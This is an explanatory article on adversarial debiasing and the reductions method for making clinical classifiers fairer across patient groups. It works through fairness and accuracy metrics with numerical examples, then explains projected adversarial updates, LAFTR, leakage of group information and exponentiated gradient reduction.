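# Adversarial debiasing and the reductions method in healthcare classifiers: accuracy costs and fairness gains

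## Group fairness and accuracy in a clinical classifier

Adversarial debiasing and the reductions method are techniques for training a classifier so that its errors, or its positive predictions, fall more evenly across groups of people. In healthcare, the classifier usually estimates whether a patient has a disease or will come to some harm, and the groups are defined by race, sex or age, which are called sensitive attributes. Both techniques change the training itself, and both can reduce accuracy because a fairness requirement limits how the model can fit the data. The apparent loss of accuracy and gain in fairness depend heavily on which measures a study uses.

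### From a patient record to a decision

A clinical classifier takes a patient record (age, blood pressure, laboratory results, sometimes an image) and returns a risk score between 0 and 1, which doctors read as the probability of the outcome. To turn this score into a decision, someone has to pick a threshold, and patients who score at or above it get the referral, scan or operation.

Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, use as a case study ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. A common threshold is 10%, which reflects a medical judgement that up to nine unnecessary advanced operations are acceptable for each one on a woman who has cancer. Discussions with clinicians from different countries gave a range of reasonable thresholds from 5% to 40%.

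The researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour (a base rate of 49%). At the 10% threshold, the model flagged 414 women with cancer (true positives) and 164 without (false positives). It did not flag 296 women without cancer (true negatives) and 20 with it (false negatives). These four counts form the confusion table, from which most fairness measures are calculated. The true positive rate (TPR), called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of patients without the outcome whom it flags, here 164 of 460, or 36%. Specificity is one minus the FPR, here 64%.

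### Two groups of 1,000 patients

Fairness measures compare these numbers between groups. In a hypothetical example, a model gives every patient one of three risk scores, and a hospital flags everyone who scores 10% or above. The outcome is twice as common in group A as in group B.

| Risk score | Group A: patients | Group A: with the outcome | Group B: patients | Group B: with the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
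| 4% | 600 | 24 | 750 | 30 |
| 20% | 160 | 32 | 200 | 40 |
| 60% | 240 | 144 | 50 | 30 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 100 |

The hospital therefore flags the patients who score 20% or 60%, which gives these confusion tables:

| | Group A: with the outcome | Group A: without | Group B: with the outcome | Group B: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 176 | 224 | 70 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 24 | 576 | 30 | 720 |

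The TPR is 176/200 = 88% in group A and 70/100 = 70% in group B. The FPR is 224/800 = 28% in group A and 180/900 = 20% in group B.

**Demographic parity** requires only that the model flag every group at the same rate. Here it flags 40% of group A and 25% of group B, a gap of 15 percentage points. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, made two objections to this criterion. First, a model could meet it by flagging the right patients in one group and the wrong ones in the other, as long as the rates matched. Second, even a perfect model fails it when base rates differ. In this case, a model that flagged exactly the patients with the outcome would flag 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

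Their alternatives take the true outcome into account. **Equal opportunity** requires the same TPR in every group; the example misses it by 18 points. **Equalized odds** requires the same TPR and the same FPR. In symbols, with $Y$ for the true outcome, $\hat{Y}$ for the decision and $G$ for the group:

$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=A, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=B, Y=y), \quad y \in \{0,1\}$$

A perfectly accurate model passes both tests. Hardt and colleagues had loans and college admissions in mind, where $Y=1$ is the good outcome, such as repaying the debt. In a clinic, $Y=1$ usually means illness, and patients benefit from being flagged because it leads to care.

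No real model satisfies equalized odds exactly, so papers report a gap, and they do not all compute the same one. Wang and Yang (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Attribute Fairness in Healthcare Predictive Modeling*, average the two differences. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *FAIM*, take the larger:

$$\text{averaged} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|\Delta \text{TPR}| + |\Delta \text{FPR}|\right) \qquad \text{maximum} = \max\left(|\Delta \text{TPR}|, |\Delta \text{FPR}|\right)$$

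In the example the differences are 18 and 8 points, so the averaged gap is 0.13 and the maximum gap is 0.18. The average is between half the maximum and the full maximum, so the gap reported for the same model can be up to twice as large under one convention as under the other. With more than two groups, Liu and colleagues use the difference between the highest and lowest rates, which tends to grow as the groups get smaller and their estimated rates get noisier.

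Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2026), in *Critical appraisal of fairness metrics for artificial intelligence-based clinical prediction models*, examined 63 such measures. They advise against both kinds of merged equalized-odds number because there is no clear rationale for how to combine the two rates. They prefer to see the TPR and FPR differences side by side, interpreted with caution because both depend on the threshold. In the hospital example, raising the threshold to 50% lowers the TPR to 72% in group A and 30% in group B, and widens the maximum gap from 0.18 to 0.42, without any retraining.

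### Accuracy, and why AUROC needs a score

Accuracy, the share of decisions that are correct, is a poor measure of performance when the outcome is uncommon. In the example, a model that flagged nobody in group B would be 90% accurate there. The actual model's accuracy is 75.2% in group A and 79.0% in group B, even though it misses a larger share of the sick patients in group B.

Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging sensitivity and specificity. It is (88% + 72%)/2 = 80% for group A and (70% + 80%)/2 = 75% for group B. But it treats a missed case and a false alarm as equally serious, and Van Calster and colleagues point out that this is almost never true in medicine.

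The most common measure of accuracy in clinical papers is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the TPR against the FPR at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, where a tie counts as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91. In the example, group A has 200 × 800 = 160,000 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without. The patient with the outcome has the higher score in 119,808 pairs, and the two tie in another 31,744, which count as 15,872. The AUROC is therefore (119,808 + 15,872)/160,000, or about 0.85. The same calculation for group B gives 0.77.

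All this presupposes a score. A model that outputs only yes or no has a single threshold and so a single point on the curve. Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, worked out what happens when analysts ask for an AUROC anyway. Most standard software draws straight lines from that one point to the two corners of the plot, and the area underneath comes to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}),$$

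which is simply balanced accuracy. Replace the scores in the example with the hospital's yes-or-no decisions, and the "AUROC" drops from 0.85 to 0.80 in group A and from 0.77 to 0.75 in group B. The hospital still flags exactly the same patients.

This problem affects the reductions method, which often returns only decisions, not scores. In Liu and colleagues' results for emergency patients in Boston, the reductions model has a sensitivity of 0.657, a specificity of 0.755 and a reported AUROC of 0.706. That AUROC is exactly the average of the other two figures, as it would be if it were computed from decisions alone. The ordinary model's AUROC was computed from real scores, so part of any difference between the two AUROCs is an artefact of how they were calculated.

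### Calibration

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged, although no woman would then reach the 10% threshold. A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match the observed rates, so about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the outcome. ADNEX was somewhat miscalibrated, with 23% more cancers in the validation data than its probabilities implied. Such errors matter most where guidelines base treatment on fixed risk thresholds. For cardiovascular disease, Matos and colleagues cite cutoffs of 7.5% for intermediate risk and 20% for high risk.

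The invented model is perfectly calibrated in both groups. For instance, among patients with a score of 4%, 24 of 600 in group A and 30 of 750 in group B have the outcome, or 4% of each group. The observed rates also match the scores in the other two rows. The model still has an equalized-odds gap of 0.18. When base rates differ, good calibration and equalized odds generally conflict, so a method that closes the gap may well make the risk estimates less well calibrated.

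### What a gap in missed cases does to patients

In screening and triage, patients get care by being flagged. The classifier misses 30 of the 100 group B patients who have the outcome, but would miss only 12 at group A's true positive rate. Because of this 18-point gap, the hospital sends 18 more group B patients home or puts them at the back of the queue.

The harm to patients from a missed case varies with the setting. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, studied models that predict who will drop out of medication treatment for opioid addiction. There a false negative can mean a lost chance to step in early, while a false positive can waste scarce staff time on needless monitoring. For chest X-rays, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms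 applied to chest radiographs*, found that classifiers consistently and selectively labelled ill patients from under-served populations as healthy, which can delay their care. The problem persists in newer models that learn from images and text together. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports a difference of about 20 percentage points in underdiagnosis between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. That paper measures underdiagnosis as the false positive rate of the label "no finding", so a false positive there is a missed illness.

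TPR and FPR are also calculated against the recorded outcome, which is sometimes wrong. Matos and colleagues cite the best-known case, which Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. A US model predicted healthcare costs as a substitute for healthcare needs. Black patients had historically had less access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were, and the model underestimated their needs. Even with equal TPRs measured against the cost label, the model could still have underestimated those needs.

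### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute is not enough

Hardt and colleagues called deleting race or sex from the inputs "fairness through unawareness" and judged it ineffective, because other features stand in for the missing one. Height and haemoglobin, for example, together reveal a good deal about a patient's sex. *Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* describes work by Banerjee and colleagues in which models predicted patients' self-reported race from several kinds of scan, even when the images were too degraded for human experts to recognize.

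Deleting sensitive attributes has uneven effects and can even widen fairness gaps. Liu and colleagues predicted hospital admission from emergency department records and compared groups defined by race and sex together. Dropping both attributes cut the maximum equalized-odds gap from 0.316 to 0.159 in Boston, but only from 0.299 to 0.252 in Singapore. Matos and colleagues describe a model, built on nearly 40,000 glaucoma patients in seven US health systems, that predicts who will need surgery within a year. Its demographic parity gap between the sexes was 0.134 without the sensitive attributes and 0.038 with them.

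### Before, during and after training

Deliberate intervention is therefore often necessary, and researchers classify the options by when they are applied. Before training, a developer can alter the data. Reweighing, for example, gives some patients more weight and others less, so that group membership and outcome are no longer correlated in the training set. After training, a developer can alter the decisions. Hardt and colleagues proposed group-specific thresholds, with the cutoff lowered for the group with more missed cases until the true positive rates match. This doesn't change the model, but whoever applies it must know each patient's group when making the decision.

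*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 35 healthcare studies published up to November 2022. Ten studies intervened before training and nine during training, and two of those nine used adversarial learning. About 86% of the studies reported success, but each used its own criteria for success, and none tested its model in real clinical use.

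Adversarial debiasing and the reductions method both act during training. Adversarial debiasing trains the predictor against an adversary, a second network trained to predict the patient's group from the predictor's output or internal representation. The reductions method turns the fairness requirement into a series of ordinary training problems that assign a penalty to each possible prediction for each patient. It then combines the resulting classifiers into a randomized mixture.

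## How adversarial debiasing works

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) describes a form of adversarial debiasing in which the adversary takes the predictor's output as input. The predictor can be any model that learns by gradient descent, from a logistic regression to a deep network. A gradient lists how fast a loss changes as each of the model's weights changes. Gradient descent lowers the loss by repeatedly moving the weights a small step against the gradient.

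### Two models and two losses

The predictor, with weights $W$, turns a patient record into a score $\hat{Y}$. Its loss $L_P$ is high when the scores fit the recorded outcomes badly. The adversary, with weights $U$, predicts the patient's group $G$ from that score, and its loss $L_A$ is high when those predictions are poor. The adversary receives the score rather than the yes-or-no decision because the decision jumps from no to yes at the threshold, so it provides no useful gradient for training the predictor.

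Each training step updates both models. The adversary's weights change to lower $L_A$, while the predictor's weights change to lower $L_P$ and raise $L_A$. After training, the developer can deploy the predictor without the adversary.

The predictor usually receives the sensitive attribute as an input, although it does not strictly need it. A small example with invented data shows why including it can help. The inputs were group membership $r$ (0 or 1) and a noisy measurement $u$ that averages one unit higher in group 1. An ordinary logistic regression learned a score based on roughly $0.7u + 0.7r$. With an adversary enforcing demographic parity, it learned roughly $0.6u - 0.6r + 0.6$. The negative weight on $r$ cancels the group difference in $u$, which would have remained in the scores if $r$ had been removed from the inputs.

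### How the adversary's inputs set the fairness criterion

For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the predictor's output. In the hypothetical hospital, the model flags 40% of the 1,000 patients in group A and 25% of the 1,000 in group B. For simplicity, suppose the adversary sees only whether each patient was flagged. Its best strategy is to guess A for every flagged patient and B for everyone else. This is correct for 400 + 750 = 1,150 of the 2,000 patients, or 57.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The advantage disappears only when the model flags both groups at the same rate.

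For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true outcome. In this hospital the outcome alone says something about the group, because it is twice as common in group A. An adversary that guessed A for everyone with the outcome and B for everyone without it would be right for 200 + 900 = 1,100 patients, or 55%, and no change to the predictor can alter that. Adding the model's decisions brings the figure to 57.5%. The predictor can only remove the extra 2.5 points, so it has no incentive to hide differences in base rates. (Real adversaries usually train on cross-entropy, a loss that also registers differences too small to flip a guess.)

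For equal opportunity, the developer trains the adversary only on patients with the outcome, so that it can exploit only a difference in true positive rates.

### The projected update

The distinctive part of the algorithm is the rule for changing the predictor's weights. Write $p = \nabla_W L_P$ for the gradient of the predictor's loss and $a = \nabla_W L_A$ for the gradient of the adversary's loss. Both are taken with respect to the predictor's weights. The predictor then moves against the direction

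$$d = p - \operatorname{proj}_a p - \alpha a, \qquad \operatorname{proj}_a p = \frac{p \cdot a}{a \cdot a}\, a.$$

The projection is the part of $p$ that lies along $a$. Subtracting it stops the predictor from improving in ways that would also help the adversary. The last term raises the adversary's loss, with a strength the developer sets through $\alpha$.

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with $p = (3, 1)$ and $a = (1, 0)$. The first weight might belong to haemoglobin, which could help to predict the outcome and also reveals a patient's sex. The second belongs to a feature that carries no information about sex. The projection of $p$ on $a$ is $(3, 0)$, so $d = (0, 1) - \alpha(1, 0) = (-\alpha, 1)$. For a small step of size $\eta$, the predictor's loss changes by about $-\eta\, p \cdot d = \eta(3\alpha - 1)$ and the adversary's by $-\eta\, a \cdot d = \eta\alpha$. With $\eta = 0.01$:

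| Update | Direction $d$ | Change in predictor's loss | Change in adversary's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no adversary | (3, 1) | −0.100 | −0.030 |
| Projection, $\alpha = 0$ | (0, 1) | −0.010 | 0 |
| Projection, $\alpha = 0.2$ | (−0.2, 1) | −0.004 | +0.002 |
| Projection, $\alpha = 1$ | (−1, 1) | +0.020 | +0.010 |
| No projection, $\alpha = 1$ | (2, 1) | −0.070 | −0.020 |

Much of the loss in accuracy occurs even at $\alpha = 0$, where the projection alone removes nine tenths of the improvement that an ordinary step would have made, because most of that improvement came through the weight that reveals sex. At $\alpha = 0.2$ the predictor still improves, but more slowly. Above $\alpha = 1/3$, including at $\alpha = 1$, it gets worse.

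To first order, the $\alpha$ term adds $\eta\alpha\,(p \cdot a)$ to the predictor's loss, so it adds nothing when the gradients $p$ and $a$ are at right angles. The increase is large when the features that predict the outcome also reveal the group, as they often do in medicine.

The last row of the table shows why the projection is needed. Without it, a step at $\alpha = 1$ still lowers the adversary's loss, so the predictor becomes easier to exploit even with the fairness term on. In this example, $\alpha$ would have to exceed 3 before the step raised the adversary's loss. Celis and Keswani (2019) give a general counter-example in *Improved Adversarial Learning for Fair Classification*. When most people in one group share the same label, the two gradients can line up so closely that the unprojected update moves away from fairness at every step. With the projection, the step always pushes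 against the adversary by $\alpha$ times the squared length of the adversary's gradient, whatever the predictor's gradient. Celis and Keswani also tested both versions on census data relabelled to strengthen the link between sex and income. The projected update came closer to demographic parity at every level of correlation.

Zhang and colleagues tried their method on the original version of those data, the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They aimed for equalized odds between women and men. Accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the error rates nearly met:

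| | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 8 points to 1, but almost entirely because the model got worse at finding high-earning men. The rate for high-earning women rose by 0.3 points. This is levelling down, where the gap closes at the expense of the better-served group without helping the other. The adversary's loss does not depend on which group's rate changes to close the gap. In a screening model, the same change would improve equalized odds while increasing the total number of missed cases.

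### Adversaries inside the network

The early layers of a neural network, called the encoder, turn a patient's record into an internal representation, a list of numbers from which the final layers compute the score. An adversary can take this representation as its input instead of the score.

The usual way to train such an adversary comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which aimed to make a classifier trained on one source of data work on another. After the encoder, the network splits into two branches, one that predicts the label and an adversary that predicts which source the example came from. A gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary leaves the forward pass unchanged but multiplies the gradient by a negative number on the backward pass. The adversary's own weights therefore receive the normal gradient and improve, while the encoder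 receives the reversed gradient and makes the adversary's task harder. The whole network trains in a single ordinary loop, without alternating updates.

Adversarial debiasing is the same method with the patient's group in place of the source of the data. The encoder's update is $p - \lambda a$, where $\lambda$ sets the adversary's strength. This update includes no projection, so the last row of the first table applies, and a small $\lambda$ may achieve nothing.

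Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, developed the idea for fairness under the name LAFTR. They had in mind a data owner who passes representations on to other organizations without knowing what those organizations will predict. LAFTR has an encoder, a classifier, an adversary and an optional decoder, which reconstructs the original record so that the representation stays useful for other tasks. The adversary's score, for demographic parity, is

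$$\Pr(\text{guess A} \mid G = A) + \Pr(\text{guess B} \mid G = B) - 1.$$

Madras and colleagues proved that no classifier built on the representation can have a demographic parity gap larger than the best adversary's score. A classifier that flags one group more often can be used to guess the group, so the best adversary must score at least as well as that guess. In the hospital example, guessing A for flagged patients scores 40% + 75% − 100% = 15%, which is exactly the demographic parity gap. The same argument covers equalized odds when the adversary is also given the true outcome, but the bound then applies to the sum of the two differences in error rates. In the example, that sum is 0.26, while the averaged gap is 0.13 and the maximum gap is 0.18.

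If an optimal adversary receives only the classifier's yes-or-no outputs, its score equals the gap. Training against it is then equivalent to adding the gap to the loss as a fairness penalty, which requires no adversary. An optimal adversary that receives the representation has more information, so its score can exceed the current classifier's gap. That score is also an upper bound on the gap of any classifier that uses the same representation.

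Madras and colleagues tested whether this matters in practice on the Heritage Health data, which hold insurance claims and physician records for more than 60,000 patients. They trained encoders to be fair between patients above and below 70 with respect to the Charlson index, a measure of how many serious conditions a patient has. They froze each encoder and trained ordinary classifiers on top of it to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. LAFTR gave the smallest equalized-odds gap on seven of the ten and cut the gap by about 20% on average compared with an unconstrained model, but it lost slightly more accuracy than the alternatives. An output-level adversary did about as well as a plain fairness penalty, as the theory would suggest, but the experiment tested transfer to new tasks, and an output-level adversary constrains only the task it trains on.

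LAFTR also averages the adversary's errors within each group before combining them. With cross-entropy, an adversary trained on a dataset that is 95% group A can do well by nearly always guessing A, and its feedback can then push the encoder in the wrong direction. This matters for hospital data, where small minorities are common.

### What the ideal optimum guarantees

Zhang and colleagues proved that the output satisfies demographic parity if the adversary is the best possible one and its loss is no lower than it would be without the output. For two groups of equal size, the loss without the output is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the entropy of a fair coin toss. The same result holds for equalized odds, except that the adversary's loss is compared with that of an adversary given only the true outcome.

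The guarantee is broader when the adversary takes the representation as its input. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026) show in *FairITR* that at the global optimum the representation has the same distribution in both groups. Any decision computed from it is then independent of the group, regardless of the final layer.

Training is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the predictor and adversary both converge, the adversary ends up with no advantage, but the proof requires a loss that is convex in the adversary's weights and concave in the predictor's. They acknowledge that most neural networks do not meet this condition. The adversary must also be expressive enough. In the 2015 paper on gradient reversal, it must be able to represent every function that the predictor's final layers can. A linear adversary, for instance, can rule out only linear relationships with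 the group.

Reaching the optimum also guarantees that the model is fair, but not that it is useful. A model that gives every patient the same score satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds perfectly. When Celis and Keswani tested the implementation of Zhang and colleagues' method in AIF360, IBM's fairness toolkit, it predicted "no" for everybody on the three datasets with the strongest correlation between sex and income. Even when a model doesn't give everyone the same prediction, a representation with no information about the group cannot support the best possible predictor if group and outcome are statistically related. This sets a minimum error when base rates differ.

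### Group information that survives

The adversary's accuracy during training is an unreliable check on whether group information has been removed, because the encoder can retain that information even when the accuracy falls to chance. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*. They trained networks on tweets, for example to predict sentiment, with an adversary predicting the author's race, sex or age group. The groups were balanced, so chance was 50%. For sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier with the same architecture as the adversary. It recovered race with 56.0% accuracy, and with 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without any adversary the figure had been 64.5%, so the method had removed only some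 of the information.

Overfitting does not explain the result, because fresh classifiers could also recover the attributes from the training tweets. A more likely reason is that the encoder is trained only against the current adversary. It can learn to represent the information in a form that the adversary's current weights do not detect, but once the encoder is frozen, a new classifier can train for long enough to detect it.

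By the theorem of Madras and colleagues, a classifier that guesses race with 56% accuracy on balanced groups has a demographic parity gap of 2 × 56% − 100% = 12 points. So someone could build a model with at least that gap on the representation that was meant to hide race. When Elazar and Goldberg trained the network to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the fresh classifier recovered race with 63.1% accuracy, which corresponds to a gap of 26 points.

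They also tried to fix the problem by strengthening the adversary, with mixed results. Enlarging it from 300 hidden units to as many as 8,000 helped for sex but not for race in the sentiment task. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 left the sentiment classifier performing at chance. Using five adversaries at once reduced the recovery of race to 54.8%, but with ten the main task failed to train.

Biomedical data show the same pattern. Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity, with an adversary on attributes such as the dataset a sample came from. A logistic regression could still recover a considerable amount of information about those attributes afterwards. The amount mostly declined as they made the adversary stronger, though not steadily. They point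 to the adversary's limited capacity and to attributes that correlate with the target, which the encoder cannot erase without losing information about age. In the Heritage Health experiment, always guessing the larger age group was right about 74% of the time. A new network trained to predict age group reached 76.1% accuracy on LAFTR's representation and 78.7% on one trained without fairness constraints, so roughly half of the advantage over guessing remained.

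Group information left in the representation matters more when other teams reuse the representation for new predictions than when a hospital deploys a single finished classifier. The hospital can measure its classifier's true and false positive rates, which are what affect care, on held-out patients, but nobody has checked the models other teams will build.

### Unstable training

The two models have opposing goals, so neither loss falls steadily, and the developer can't rely on a falling loss as a sign that training is working. Zhang and colleagues call their method "hard to get right and often touchy". At first, training kept getting stuck, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to the equalized odds they wanted. It helped to increase $\alpha$ as the square root of the number of steps while shrinking the predictor's step size. They also had to design the adversary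 so that it could not end up ignoring the predictor's output. There is evidently no settled procedure, since Celis and Keswani instead decreased $\alpha$ over time. They found that the rate of decay made little difference.

*Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) illustrates the consequences on the Adult dataset, where adversarial debiasing had an accuracy of 81.6 ± 1.3% and a demographic parity gap of 16.3 ± 7.5 points. The paper's fairness penalty, which needs no adversary, achieved 83.0 ± 0.5% accuracy and a gap of 2.1 ± 0.9 points. Researchers rarely tune a rival method as carefully as their own, so the averages may favor the penalty. The wide spread in adversarial debiasing's results is harder to attribute to tuning, and it means that a single training run is weak evidence about the method on any dataset, including clinical ones.

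### Later repairs

Some repairs are meant to make the adversary work better. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) includes a proof that, under certain conditions, training converges without leaking the protected attributes. On eight datasets, the method hid those attributes better than earlier methods did.

Other methods add a simpler safeguard in case the adversary fails. Celis and Keswani added a direct penalty on group differences to the adversary's objective. They also saved the most accurate model that met a chosen fairness threshold at any point in training, so the result did not depend on the last training step. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (2025) adds a penalty on the difference in average output between groups, in case adversarial training does not converge.

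Chen and colleagues do much the same for models that recommend treatments, by penalizing the covariance between the output and the group. For two groups, that covariance is the difference in average output multiplied by the two group shares. Zero covariance is a weaker target than full independence, since two groups can have the same average output and very different spreads, but ordinary gradient descent can reach it. They tested the method on data from 5,735 critically ill patients, using a model that recommends who should have a right heart catheterization, a procedure that measures heart function directly. Recommendation rates for patients with and without private insurance differed by 1.2 percentage points, compared with 4.6 to 10.0 points under conventional methods. Only one of those conventional methods had better estimated outcomes.

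Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, take a different approach and treat fairness as something to test before release. The user chooses the largest acceptable demographic parity gap $\varepsilon$ and an acceptable probability of failure $\delta$. Their method, FRG, then works as follows:

1. It sets aside part of the training data (10% in their experiments) and uses the rest to find a representation that seems likely to pass.
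2. It freezes that representation and trains a separate adversary on it, much like Elazar and Goldberg's fresh classifier.
3. It runs the adversary on the data it set aside and computes a confidence interval for the difference between groups in how often the adversary says "yes".
4. If the whole interval lies within $\varepsilon$ of zero, it returns the representation. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

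It does not try again after a failure, because repeated attempts on the same held-out data would eventually produce a pass by luck.

Suppose the held-out data contain 500 patients from each group, and the adversary outputs "yes" for 52% of one group and 48% of the other. The difference is 4 percentage points, but with $\delta = 0.1$ the upper end of the interval is about 9 points, so the representation fails if the limit is 8. With 5,000 patients per group, the upper end would be under 6 points and the representation would pass. A small hospital may therefore get no model because it has too little data to show that the difference is within the limit.

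Luo and colleagues ran each method 20 times on the Adult data, the Heritage Health data and a larger set of income records, with $\delta = 0.1$. FRG stayed within the limit in at least 90% of runs and returned a solution at least 90% of the time. LAFTR and several other methods often broke the limit on test data even when they had met it on validation data.

The guarantee still depends on an optimal adversary, and FRG can only approximate one by training a network, so a better adversary could in principle find a gap that the test missed. The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble those in the data, which can easily be untrue at another hospital. The main version of FRG covers only demographic parity, although Luo and colleagues describe extensions to equal opportunity and equalized odds.

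## How the reductions method works

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reductions method, which does not use an adversary. In computer science, a reduction turns a new problem into one that existing software can solve. This method turns fair classification into cost-sensitive classification, in which each patient has one penalty for being flagged and another for not being flagged. It writes the fairness criterion as limits on how far each group's rates may stray from the average, measures how far a classifier exceeds those limits on the training data, and retrains the classifier with new penalties until it meets them.

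### Fairness criteria as linear limits

For demographic parity, the limits compare each group's flag rate with the rate for all patients. Write $h(X)=1$ when classifier $h$ flags a patient with record $X$, and let $\varepsilon$ be the tolerance. Every group $a$ must then satisfy

$$-\varepsilon \le \Pr(h(X)=1 \mid G=a) - \Pr(h(X)=1) \le \varepsilon.$$

Each two-sided limit counts as two constraints, so two groups give four. At its 10% threshold, the hypothetical hospital flags 40% of group A, 25% of group B and 32.5% of everyone. Each group is 7.5 points away from the average, so a tolerance of one point would rule this classifier out. Fairlearn's *Mitigation* guide warns that two groups can still differ from each other by up to twice the tolerance, because each is compared only with the average. (Fairlearn is the open-source toolkit in which Agarwal and colleagues published their code.)

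Equalized odds applies the same limits twice, once among patients with the outcome and once among those without it, which makes eight constraints for two groups. Equal opportunity uses only the four constraints for patients with the outcome. The method can handle any criterion that is linear in averages over a fixed set of patients. It can't handle calibration, because calibration concerns the patients who received a given score, and that set changes when the classifier changes.

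### A price on each violation

The aim is the lowest error that the constraints allow, but ordinary training software does not accept constraints. The Lagrangian moves them into the objective:

$$L(Q,\lambda) = \operatorname{err}(Q) + \sum_k \lambda_k\,\big(\gamma_k(Q) - \varepsilon\big).$$

$\gamma_k$ is the quantity that constraint $k$ limits, such as group A's flag rate minus the overall rate. The multiplier $\lambda_k \ge 0$ is the penalty for each unit of violation. $Q$ is a randomized classifier, which is a weighted mixture of ordinary classifiers. The software draws one of them for each prediction.

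Agarwal and colleagues treat the problem as a game in which a learner picks $Q$ to minimize $L$ and an opponent picks the Lagrange multipliers to maximize it, with their sum limited to $B$. When a constraint is violated, the opponent can increase $L$ by raising that constraint's multiplier. When all the constraints hold, setting every multiplier to zero is a best choice for the opponent. At equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing its choice alone, and $Q$ has the lowest error of any mixture that meets the constraints, apart from a small slack that shrinks as $B$ grows.

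The equilibrium exists because the error and flag rates of a mixture are weighted averages of the rates of the classifiers in it. A single classifier may have no acceptable way to meet the constraints. In the hospital, for example, the three risk scores divide group A into blocks of 60%, 16% and 24%, and group B into blocks of 75%, 20% and 5%. A deterministic rule based on group and score can flag exactly equal shares of both groups only by flagging nobody or everybody.

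Exponentiated gradient reduction (EGR), the main algorithm, looks for the equilibrium as follows:

1. Set a running total $\theta_k = 0$ for every constraint.
2. Compute the prices, $\lambda_k = B\,e^{\theta_k} / \big(1 + \sum_j e^{\theta_j}\big)$.
3. Train the classifier $h_t$ that minimizes $L$ at those prices.
4. Measure its violations and update the totals, $\theta_k \leftarrow \theta_k + \eta\,(\gamma_k(h_t) - \varepsilon)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.
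5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until neither player could gain more than a chosen amount $\nu$ by departing from the average of its past choices. Return the mixture that gives equal weight to every classifier trained so far.

The exponential makes the Lagrange multiplier on a violated constraint grow by a factor instead of a fixed amount. The 1 in the denominator lets the multipliers sum to less than their maximum total, so they can all fall towards zero when no constraint is violated.

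### One round in numbers

With the prices fixed, step 3 is cost-sensitive classification. Under demographic parity, leaving a patient unflagged costs 1 if the patient has the outcome and 0 otherwise. Flagging costs 1 if the patient does not have the outcome, plus a shift that depends on the group:

$$\delta_a = \frac{\lambda_a}{p_a} - \sum_{a'} \lambda_{a'}.$$

Here $p_a$ is the group's share of all patients, and $\lambda_a$ is its net multiplier, the penalty for exceeding the average minus the penalty for falling short of it.

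Suppose the two groups are equal in size, and the net multipliers are +0.1 for group A and −0.1 for group B. The multipliers sum to zero, so flagging costs 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 more in group A and 0.2 less in group B:

| Patient | Cost of not flagging | Cost of flagging | Training label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, with the outcome | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Group A, without | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
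| Group B, with the outcome | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Group B, without | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

The last two columns convert the costs into a label and a weight, a form that most software accepts. The label is the prediction with the lower cost, and the weight is the difference between the two costs. A large enough shift also changes labels. If $\delta$ were 1.3 in group A, flagging a patient there with the outcome would have a cost of 1.3, and not flagging them would have a cost of 1. The training set would therefore label that patient as healthy, with a weight of 0.3.

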